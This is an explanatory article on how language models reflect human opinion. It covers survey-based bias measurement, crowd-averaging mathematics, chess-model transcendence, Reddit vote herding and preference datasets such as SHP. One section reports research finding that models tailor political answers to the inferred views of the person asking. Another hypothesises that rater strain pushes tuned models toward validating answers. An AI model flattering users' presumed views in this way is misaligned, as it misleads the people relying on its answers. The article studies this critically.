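| Model that splits evenly | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.92 |

The first model always gives the answer most residents favour, yet it gets the lowest score. The second opposes closure 60% of the time, although 60% of residents support it, and still scores higher because its answers are spread out. A low score can mean that a model has the wrong slant, too little spread or both, so the score alone can't establish a political bias.

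### The first results, from 2023

Santurkar and colleagues applied this score to nine models using OpinionQA, their dataset of 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, with answers from 60 demographic groups. All 60 groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. For most models, the gap with the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

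The base models came closest to moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models came closer to liberals, graduates and people with high incomes. Many later discussions repeat this as a finding that human feedback makes models liberal, but the scores for two OpenAI models show something more complicated:

| American group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change |
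|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The tuned model matched every group less closely than the base model did, even liberals. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, such as approval of President Biden, while real liberals disagree with one another. Santurkar and colleagues describe the result as close to a caricature. The model captured the most common opinions of liberals and moderates but not the range of opinion within either group, which is an instance of mode collapse. Its slant also varied by topic, and on religion it came closest to conservatives.

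*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. It used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each of two sets of percentages with their average. This measure ignores the order of the options, so "agree" and "strongly disagree" count as equally far from "strongly agree". *Mind the Gap* (2026), on public opinion in Asia, still uses a version of it.

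The one Anthropic model tested came closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. It too had lost the range of opinion within those countries. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. On another question, telling the model to answer as a Russian produced a stereotype. It called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, while about 31% of Russians do.

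### What has changed on current models

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the national pattern persists. The eight models it tested came closest to countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile, and were further from countries such as Myanmar and Egypt. Such rankings need some caution because evenly spread answers can produce a false match, as with Mongolia earlier. The study also found that switching languages brought answers closer to the opinions of that language's speakers in over 82% of 240 tests. In 2023, by contrast, the Anthropic model was still closer to Americans than to Russians when asked in Russian. Both results can be true, since a model can move towards Russians and remain closer to Americans.

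The left-of-centre slant persists too, under standard test conditions. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave 1,540 Pew questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six answered more like Democrats than like Republicans, on 57% to 63% of the questions. On 500 questions that divide the parties sharply, the researchers then changed one thing, a sentence about who was asking:

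| Person asking | Questions on which a model answers more like Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| University researcher | Within 5 points of the above |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

So a model that looks progressive in a standard test can give mostly conservative answers to a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel think the models respond to an unidentified questioner as if to an academic who wants a liberal answer. When asked which answer the questioner hoped to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time.

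The sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is ambiguous, and a model might take it as a request to answer in character. Presenting the questioner as a researcher from the conservative Heritage Foundation avoids that ambiguity, and it produced a smaller version of the same pattern. The starting point may also partly explain why the shift to the right was much larger, since models that already agree with Democrats on three quarters of the questions have less room to move left.

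The slant also depends on whether the question is about principles or a concrete decision. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in before elections and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 were left of the parliament's average. Barmettler then had leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, using summaries from the official booklets. Of the eight models that gave enough answers, most voted closest to the centre and centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes.

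These referendums also test unusually directly whether a model reflects the typical view, because the majority's choice is on record. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority on 47 of the 48, and Grok 4.20 on only 29. But the results were public, and GPT-5.4 matched 12 of the 13 referendums in which the winning side got 55% of the vote or less. Remembering the results would explain that better than sharing the average Swiss voter's outlook.

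Models also closely resemble one another. On the questionnaire, the leading models from 19 families agreed with one another more (92.3%) than members of the same Swiss party did (88.6%). Grok may be an exception to the general slant. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), some evaluations place it with the left-leaning majority, while another found it was the only right-leaning model among eight.

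### Do forced choices measure views?

Critics object that a forced choice may measure a habit of answering rather than a view. Suppose a model picks the first option 70% of the time, regardless of that option's content. If "close the centre" comes first, the model seems to favour closure by 70 to 30. With the options reversed, it seems to oppose closure by the same margin. Averaging over both orders gives 50–50, which shows that the model had no preference between the policies.

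Santurkar and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the options and rewording the prompts, and their main results held. Törnberg and Schimmel's test with the sentence about the questioner provides further evidence. They kept the questions and options the same, so a fixed habit of choosing the first option could not have turned liberal answers into conservative ones.

The objection does hold for some models. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 Swiss referendums and Mistral Large on 40. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Voting this way would make them look right-wing on a questionnaire with only left-wing proposals. A good questionnaire therefore needs proposals from both sides, just as it needs options in different orders.

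Wording is harder to balance than order. Barmettler cites Röttger and colleagues, who compared models' results on the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, to a spinning arrow because the results changed with the prompt. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) treats how researchers construct prompts as a separate source of error. Barmettler counters with a study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which differences between models explained over 90% of the variation in answers and phrasing explained under 2%. If that holds generally, surveys can rank models reliably even when each model's exact position is uncertain.

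A multiple-choice answer also doesn't establish what a model will write in a conversation. Durmus and colleagues warn that pollsters designed these surveys for people, so their validity for models is limited. Free-text responses partly support the survey results. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), models wrote opinionated summaries, and almost all of them still leaned left. The surveys therefore seem to detect something real about how models answer, but the result holds for a particular questioner and kind of question.

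### Four possible sources of slant

A slant could enter through the people who write online, the raters, the written instructions or the company's policy. In principle, changing one at a time would separate them:

| Possible source | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Writers | Base models trained on different text, before any tuning |
| Raters | The same model tuned on different people's ratings |
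| Instructions | The same raters working to different guidelines |
| Company policy | The same model before and after a change of policy |

The people who wrote the training text are clearly responsible for part of the mismatch. Every OpenAI and AI21 model that Santurkar and colleagues tested represented people over 65 poorly, including base models, which had not been trained on human feedback. The political slant is harder to trace to the writers. The base models in that study came closest to the views of moderates, and Barmettler cites work by Faulborn and colleagues in which base models started near the centre and moved left with instruction tuning. The models in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* already leaned left before the researchers trained them further, but some may have had earlier tuning.

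That study does show that later training can cause a slant. Training on left-wing views moved the models left on most issues, and training on right-wing views moved them right, with a larger effect. Raters with one-sided preferences could presumably do the same, but the raters' politics are a weak explanation for the slant of OpenAI's early models. Only 17% of the InstructGPT raters who answered the survey were American, and Filipino and Bangladeshi contractors had no obvious reason to share the opinions of American liberals. The raters' youth and education may have mattered, as may the guidelines and the screening for agreement with OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI may also have used different raters for its later commercial models.

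For Anthropic's 2023 model, the ratings seem to have mattered less. Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. The model was also trained on written principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but its opinions were still closest to those of Americans and other Western populations. The principles may have had little effect, or the model's opinions might have been even more American without them. There is no way to know without comparing it to a version trained on different principles.

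Company policy is easiest to see in refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to vote on 98% of the Swiss referendums when Barmettler asked in German with the short summaries. Policy is a less convincing explanation for a slant that many companies' models share. On his questionnaire, neither a developer's country nor whether its model was open made a detectable difference. Similar training text could explain this similarity, as could training models on one another's output. But questions about Swiss domestic policy are unlikely to reveal every national difference, and other researchers he cites found that Chinese models were more favourable to centralised government.

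Company policy also shapes the other three sources, because a company selects the text, hires the raters and writes their guidelines. For example, OpenAI's screening test for hiring raters made them more like the researchers before they had compared any answers for training. Outsiders could run the missing comparisons on an open model such as Olmo 3, but they would first have to collect new human ratings, because the model's own preference data came mostly from machines.

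## When averaging cancels mistakes and when it keeps them

Residents who disagree about closing a city centre can all be right about what they want. On the birthday puzzle, most of a crowd is simply wrong. According to a common argument, pooling deals with mistakes of this sort. One person guesses too high, another guesses too low, and a model that learns from thousands of people ends up closer to the truth than most of them. The argument depends on four premises:

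1. The question has a true answer.
2. People's errors are independent, so one person's mistake tells us nothing about the next person's.
3. The errors are centred on the truth, so high guesses balance low ones.
4. Training really does average what people contribute.

The car question fails the first premise because it has no true answer. Many other questions have one, and for those, whether pooling helps depends on the remaining premises.

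### An ox at a livestock show

Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, examined 787 guesses from a competition in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. He reported a median guess of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found that these figures were each off by a pound. The median guess was 1,208 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,197, which was also the mean guess.

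Individual guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. If 787 people guess independently with that much spread around the truth, their mean should typically miss by about 2 pounds. A very close result was therefore likely, though an exact match took some luck.

The conditions were unusually good. The fee discouraged jokers, the prize rewarded accuracy, and some of the competitors were butchers and farmers. Galton also remarked that no speeches had swayed their judgment. One competition can't show how often crowds do this well, and people tend to retell the successes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that a crowd's advantage over one randomly chosen forecaster is often modest.

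### Majorities that are nearly always right, or nearly always wrong

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out a similar result for votes in 1785. Each voter chooses between two answers and is right with probability p, independently of the others. With 101 voters, the majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k), summing over k from 51 to 101

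Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. The table compares this with a smaller group:

| Chance that one voter is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 30% | 8% | Under 0.01% |

People usually cite the theorem for its top row, but it works equally well in the other direction. The bottom row describes the birthday puzzle if 70% of raters prefer the wrong answer, "about 183", to the correct one, "23". Recruiting more raters then makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

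Independence is also hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a secret ballot stops voters from copying each other but does not make their votes independent, because they have usually heard the same witnesses and learned the same concepts. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that what really happened affects jurors' votes only through the evidence they share. A larger jury is therefore a more reliable guide to what that evidence suggests, even when the evidence is misleading.

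Suppose the evidence is sound in 90% of cases, where each juror is right 64% of the time, and misleading in the other 10%, where each is right only 24% of the time. Overall, each juror is still right 60% of the time. But a jury of 101 gets nearly all the sound cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 90% of the time, rather than the 98% it would reach if jurors erred independently. Even a larger jury can't do better than 90%.

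### How much error survives averaging

For numerical guesses, a short formula separates the errors that averaging removes from those it keeps. Write person i's guess as

guess = truth + b + eᵢ

The shared bias, b, is how far people tend to be wrong in the same direction. The personal deviation, eᵢ, averages zero and has standard deviation s. The correlation between two people's deviations is ρ, which is 0 if the deviations are independent and 1 if they always match.

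The mean of n guesses misses the truth by b plus the average of the n deviations. Squaring the sum of the deviations gives n squares, each worth s² on average, and n(n − 1) products of two different people's deviations, each worth ρs². The products of b with the deviations average out to zero. This leaves

expected squared error = b² + (1/n²) × (n × s² + n(n − 1) × ρ × s²)

= b² + s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

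Only the last part, (1 − ρ)/n, shrinks as the crowd grows. The table gives the typical error, meaning the square root of this formula, when s is 20:

| Number of people | Independent, no shared bias | Correlation of 0.2, no shared bias | Independent, shared bias of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |

When people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, going from 100 people to 10,000 barely reduces the typical error, which never falls below 8.9 however large the crowd. Averaging 100 such people gives about the same typical error as averaging five independent ones.

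*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies an equivalent formula to the people who rate chatbots' answers. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they count as about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but raters often share a vendor and a set of guidelines, so a value of zero would be surprising.

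Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who are mainly concerned with stress, suggest that raters working under strain may favour soothing, validating answers. In one hypothetical case, a fifth of the ratings come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the soothing answer by 15 percentage points. The overall preference then shifts by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, however many raters there are. At an optimisation strength of β = 10, an ideal tuned model that was equally likely to give either answer before tuning would then give the soothing one 77% of the time. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have no direct evidence that it happens.

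### What happens when people see each other's guesses

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when guesses stop being independent. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions about Switzerland. Each student gave five estimates in a row for each question, and earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing with the others. Between estimates, students saw either the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or no information.

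When students saw the others' estimates or their average, their own estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident.

An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use helps to explain this. The average squared error of individual guesses equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. If a group's mean is 10 too high and its guesses have a standard deviation of 20, a typical individual error is √(100 + 400), or about 22. If discussion cuts the standard deviation to 5 without changing the mean, the typical error falls to about 11. Individuals improve by moving towards the group's mean, but the truth, which was half a standard deviation from that mean, is now two standard deviations away. Anyone who takes the closer agreement as a sign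 of greater accuracy will be misled, because the mean is still 10 too high.

The experiment also produced evidence against the premise that errors are centred on the truth. These are results from the first round, before anyone had seen another person's estimate:

| Question | True value | Mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
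| Length of the border with Italy (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| Registered murders in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Registered assaults in 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

On all six questions the median was too low and the ordinary mean was too high, because a few enormous guesses pulled it up. The geometric mean, in which a guess ten times too high balances one ten times too low, did better, but it was also below the truth every time. It was closer to the truth than individual first guesses in 77% of cases, compared with 21% for the ordinary mean. Although people guessed privately, their errors were not centred on the truth, and the crowd's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of average.

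*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced earlier experimental results with a simple mathematical model and concluded that social influence can help or hurt, depending on how varied and how accurate the group is to begin with. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found support for this in four experiments with 2,885 people. Discussion in which some people had more say than others tended to help when the first guesses included a few wildly high ones that would otherwise dominate the mean, and tended to hurt when they didn't.

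Groups can also learn whom to trust. In simulations for *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, averaging independent guesses worked better when members had similar skills, but discussion worked better in the long run when some were much better than others. This requires the group to find out who was right. People who upvote posts online usually see the existing score, so earlier votes influence them without their learning whose votes were right.

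### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Even when people's errors would cancel in an average, the training method has to do the averaging. Next-word prediction alone does not, because it teaches a model the whole range of what people write, including their mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows how a model can still outperform everyone it learned from.

The researchers trained small models on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. Each model learned only to predict the next character in the record, without being given the rules or the players' strength. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500, where higher ratings mean stronger players. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against a chess program set to three levels.

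At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most probable move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The low temperature was essential because at a temperature of 1, an ideal model copies a randomly chosen player at every move. Its expected result in any position is therefore the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the highest of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model cannot beat the best player it learned from, provided every player is equally likely to supply the move in each position.

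Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% split equally among six different blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 73%, and near zero the model always plays it. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players the model learned from, and the best move wins because the blunders are split six ways.

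The measurements fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched the chess program's first choice from 23% to 30%. It improved the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average but by more than 5 in some positions, as would be expected if it removed occasional blunders.

However, the same vote would make a shared mistake more frequent. If 45% of players make the same tempting blunder and 40% find the best move, the model at a temperature near zero makes that blunder every time. Strong optimisation on ratings can have the same effect at an ordinary temperature, as it did with the wrong answer to the birthday puzzle.

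The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. The stronger players' moves did vary less, at least in the common positions where the researchers could measure this. Another possibility is that such a small model, which is given a list of moves rather than the board, can't play much above 1500 whatever games it is trained on. The researchers also stress that removing errors in this way isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

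### When only a minority knows the answer

A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested the same idea with facts. The researchers invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated experts who each knew some facts and had the rest wrong. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on the experts' writing. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

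Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions, so a vote may not produce the right answer. But a model can still learn it if the people who know a subject write about it more than those who don't. Suppose 10% of people know the answer to the birthday puzzle and 90% believe it is 183. If those who know write about the puzzle 20 times as often, 69% of the text gives the right answer.

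They tested this with simulated experts who each knew just 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts writing mostly about their own specialities, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, but it fell when they wrote more about other subjects. The experts' mistakes seem to have been largely random, though, so this was an easier test than a misconception that nearly everyone believes would be.

This way of reaching the truth works better for written text than for ratings. Writers choose their subjects, but paid raters judge whatever prompts the company gives them, and the rating of someone who has never seen the birthday puzzle counts as much as a statistician's. Ordinary users may be even less able to judge an answer, since they often ask about things they don't know.

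A model can also combine what different people know. In another experiment, each question required two linked facts, and no single expert knew both. The model answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. A model trained on data from many specialists can therefore give correct answers that none of them could, even when there is no majority to follow.

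### A jury of models

Developers now often use models in place of human raters, but polling several models may not make their mistakes independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models with multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The majority's answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. At least one of the 15 tested models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote could not identify which models were right.

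*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models from the same company, or built on the same design, were more likely to agree when both were wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors. A developer who replaces raters with several leading models may therefore remove individual carelessness but keep the mistakes the models share.

### Answers that a program can check

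When a program checks the answers, training can favor the right answer even if the model rarely gives it. Suppose a model solves a problem in only 1 of 100 attempts. A majority vote among those attempts would miss the right answer. But at β = 10, a verifiable reward of one point multiplies the right answer's odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, so the ideal tuned model gives it more than 99% of the time.

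However, a model has to produce the right answer at least occasionally, or there is nothing to reward. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open models and took a majority vote over 16 answers to each. When the majority was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16. Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. Running programs to compute the answer helped more, correcting more errors than it introduced at every level of agreement they tested. The study tested finished models, but the same shortage of correct attempts limits training.

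Models can go well beyond what people have already worked out when good checkers exist. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, after mathematicians had tried for more than 160 years. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that this kind of checking is a far stricter test than asking another model whether an argument looks convincing.

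A checker covers only what someone has managed to write a test for. On the birthday puzzle, a checker that tests only for the number 23 gives full marks to an answer with the right number and a muddled explanation. No reliable checker exists for much of what people ask, such as whether a summary is fair or which of two medical explanations is less misleading.

Even a question of fact may be impossible to check in time for training. To find out whether closing the city centre would clean the air, the city could close it for a few months and take measurements. A rater who has to choose between two answers today can't do that, and will probably rely on the same news stories as the other raters.

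## Early votes and prominent voices in the data

Like the Zurich students who saw each other's guesses, people who vote online usually don't judge independently, because they see the scores and rankings that earlier votes produced. A loud-first effect is the extra weight that contributions gain from being early, prominent or by prolific people, regardless of quality.

Suppose someone posts the birthday puzzle on a forum. At nine o'clock one person answers "about 183", and at eleven another answers "23". The wrong answer can gain an advantage in four ways:

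1. It is early, so for two hours nobody can vote for the right answer.
2. It stands at the top of the page, where more people read it.
3. It is visibly popular, and readers take its score of 40 as a sign that it is right.
4. Its author posts a great deal and repeats it in twenty other threads.

Most sites mix these effects. An early answer collects the first votes, the votes move it up the page, and its position and score then attract more votes. Hiding the scores would stop readers from following the crowd, but it wouldn't help an answer that nobody scrolls down to.

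### A random first vote

A comment with many upvotes may just be good, so vote counts alone can't show whether early votes cause later ones. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) therefore assigned early votes at random, in a five-month experiment covering 101,281 comments on an unnamed site similar to Reddit. An artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment. If 50 in 1,000 viewers would have upvoted it without the artificial vote, 66 would with it. The artificial upvote also raised a comment's final score by 25% on average.

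Artificial downvotes attracted more downvotes, but they also prompted other people to correct them with upvotes, and the two roughly cancelled out over time. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the artificial votes drew more people into voting but not a noticeably different kind of person, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions. The herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

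That site listed comments by date, so an extra vote could not move a comment up the page. On Reddit it can. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, gave random votes to new Reddit posts and comments, left others alone as a control group, and checked the scores four days later. The total sample was 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments:

| Change in average final score | Unnamed site, comments | Reddit posts | Reddit comments |
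|---|---|---|---|
| After an artificial upvote | +25% | +11% | No clear effect |
| After an artificial downvote | Little net effect | −5% | −37% |

The results for downvotes conflict, probably because the sites are designed differently. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, so in a long discussion one downvote can hide a comment from people who might otherwise have voted it back up.

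The averages also depend heavily on a few very popular posts. At least half of the Reddit posts finished with a score of 2 or less, with or without an early vote. But an early upvote made a post about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000.

### Position and visible popularity

Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, separated the effect of a post's position from that of its visible popularity. They showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of ten posts from the site's popular feed and asked which ones they wanted to read. The order of the posts varied between users, and only some users saw the numbers of votes and comments.

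Moving a post from the top to the lower half of the screenshot cut its odds of selection by about 40%, though only 5% of participants named position as a reason for their choices. Position had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought a post was. Showing the vote counts made no detectable difference, but most of these posts already had tens of thousands of votes, so the counts did little to set them apart. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the finding about first votes.

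The Music Lab experiment tested how far such effects can build up. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, listen to and download 48 unknown songs. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others among eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. They measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group that saw no download counts.

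Seeing the download counts made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so. It also made success harder to predict, because the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were larger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of downloads instead of placing them randomly in a grid. The best songs still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

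*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, inverted the popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real over time. A developer who collects votes from the web has data from only one such world and can't see which songs, or answers, would have won in the other seven.

### The advantage of early comments

Most of the evidence on early comments is observational. In *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024) collected 3.16 million replies from 11 Reddit forums about mental health and had GPT-4 rate each one for qualities such as relevance and empathy. Replies from the first half hour were rated lower on average than those from the next half hour, but earlier replies tended to receive more upvotes. The top reply in a thread averaged 5.6 out of 10, about the same as a typical reply.

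Ye and colleagues calculate that ranking by GPT-4's ratings would raise the quality of the top reply by 39%. That figure is too high, because they use the same ratings to choose the best reply and to measure its quality. Their test of a smaller change is more convincing. Reddit breaks ties in favour of the older comment. When the researchers broke ties at random instead, the top tenth of replies became better than the next tenth, whereas it had been worse under Reddit's ranking.

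Early replies get more votes partly because they are on the page longer. To measure this effect, Ye and colleagues simulated voters who arrive at a steady rate and vote for any available reply at random. Early replies still did best, but by a smaller margin than in the real data. The researchers attribute the difference to Reddit's ranking. But real readers probably arrive mostly while a post is new, so time on the page may explain more of the advantage than the simulation suggests.

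Hacker News, a technology news site, allows a cleaner comparison. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) looked at articles that entered the site's ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. Where these articles first appeared depended partly on chance. Those that started on the front page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those that started on the second page. After adjusting for the time and day of submission, the paper found that a front-page start added 57 upvotes on average.

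Early comments can also gain an advantage on a site that doesn't rank by votes. In *Top Comment or Flop Comment?*, Risch and Krestel (2020) studied 61 million comments on the website of the *Guardian*, a British newspaper. The site listed the oldest comments first, and earlier comments received more upvotes. They correct for this by comparing each comment with those in the same position in other discussions. If the third comment in a discussion gets 20% of the votes given to the first ten, it counts as popular only if third comments usually get a smaller share. Anyone who trains a model on votes could make the same adjustment.

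### People who post a great deal

Glenski and Weninger cite a rule of thumb that 90% of a site's users only read, 9% vote or edit, and 1% contribute new content. The real shares vary, but the few who write determine what the others can vote on. On the *Guardian*'s site, 1.2 million people wrote the 61 million comments, an average of about 51 each, and some will have written far more.

A prolific writer influences a base model even if nobody upvotes their posts, because training on next-word prediction gives every token equal weight, no matter who wrote it. Suppose 60 of 100 residents oppose closing the city centre to cars and 40 support it. Each resident writes one post, except for one supporter who writes 200 of the same length. Supporters have written 239 of the 299 posts, so a base model that learned this text perfectly would produce posts in favour of the closure about 80% of the time,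 although most residents oppose it.

This follows from the training loss and needs no assumption about herding. The size of the effect in real training data is much harder to establish, because developers rarely know how many people wrote their text. Writing a lot doesn't guarantee votes. *Talking to the crowd* (2015) found that the highest-scoring comment in a Reddit discussion rarely came from the participant with the highest standing.

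### From votes to training text

OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose the text for GPT-2, its 2019 model. The dataset, WebText, contained pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's term for net votes. A post starts with one point, so two upvotes were enough. At least half the posts in Glenski and Weninger's experiment never reached that score, so a single early vote could decide whether a page entered the dataset, unless another post also linked to it.

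Newer datasets use votes less directly. *DataComp-LM* trained its quality classifier partly on top-voted answers from a forum called Explain Like I'm Five. Ettinger and colleagues used text from the same forum, along with three collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, to train the classifier for Olmo 3.

The votes probably have little influence on the classifier. Its bad examples are random web pages, not the losing answers from the same threads, so it can't learn what separates a winning answer from a losing one. It mostly learns what this kind of writing looks like. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that count most towards a high score, including "Edit:", "ELI5" (the forum's abbreviation) and "Answer:". *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) tested a classifier trained on the same sources, which gave some nonsense a perfect score and some informative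 text a zero.

The forum's prominence may therefore matter more than the order of its comments. Its style of explanation helps determine which of billions of documents are kept, and would do so even if a different answer had won in every thread.

Other developers choose Reddit text without relying mainly on its scores. For *FlexOlmo* (2025), researchers searched filtered Reddit threads with queries adapted from a knowledge test, kept the five best matches for each query and prepared a rewritten version of these for training. Rewriting can preserve a popular claim but removes much of the original wording.

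### Two comments and a timestamp

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Ethayarajh, Zhang, Wang and Jurafsky last updated in 2023, turns votes into training data for reward models. It contains 385,000 comparisons from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Each comparison pairs two comments on the same post and labels one as preferred.

Its creators knew that early comments have an advantage, so they keep a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. With the two answers to the birthday puzzle, the rule works like this:

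| Score of "about 183", posted at 9:00 | Score of "23", posted at 11:00 | Comparison in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | "23" preferred |
| 60 | 40 | None |

In the first row, "23" won despite having less time to collect votes. In the second, "about 183" may have won only because it was posted first, so we can learn little from the pair. Under the rule, extra time on the page can't explain a win.

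The dataset's creators acknowledge that herding remains a problem because Reddit scores are public and influence voters, so the results may differ from what people would choose if they voted independently. They also warn that Reddit users are disproportionately male and Western, and that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

In *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, a user called rayhou (2023) asked whether Reddit's ordering of comments was a problem too. The Stanford team replied that a later comment with a higher score must have overcome these biases at some point, so the direction of the preference is valid. But the team also acknowledged that earlier voters have more influence, because those voters determine which comment benefits from the biases afterwards.

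That defence is overstated when scores are close. If two comments have 3 points each, the next vote puts one ahead, and its higher score and better position can then attract more votes. The team recommends training on pairs where one score is at least twice the other, and reports that this improves predictions. But herding also widens gaps, so a large lead may still result from a few lucky early votes.

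Because the timestamp rule admits a pair only when the later comment wins, the first comment in a thread can almost never be the preferred one, however good it is. A reward model could therefore learn to favour traits typical of later comments, such as greater length or references to earlier replies.

The Stanford team trained a preference model, SteamSHP-XL, on these comparisons and on some of Anthropic's. It predicted the preferred answer in 72.8% of test pairs. This figure measures agreement with the recorded preferences, including any that resulted from herding among voters.

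### The Wisdom of the Loudest

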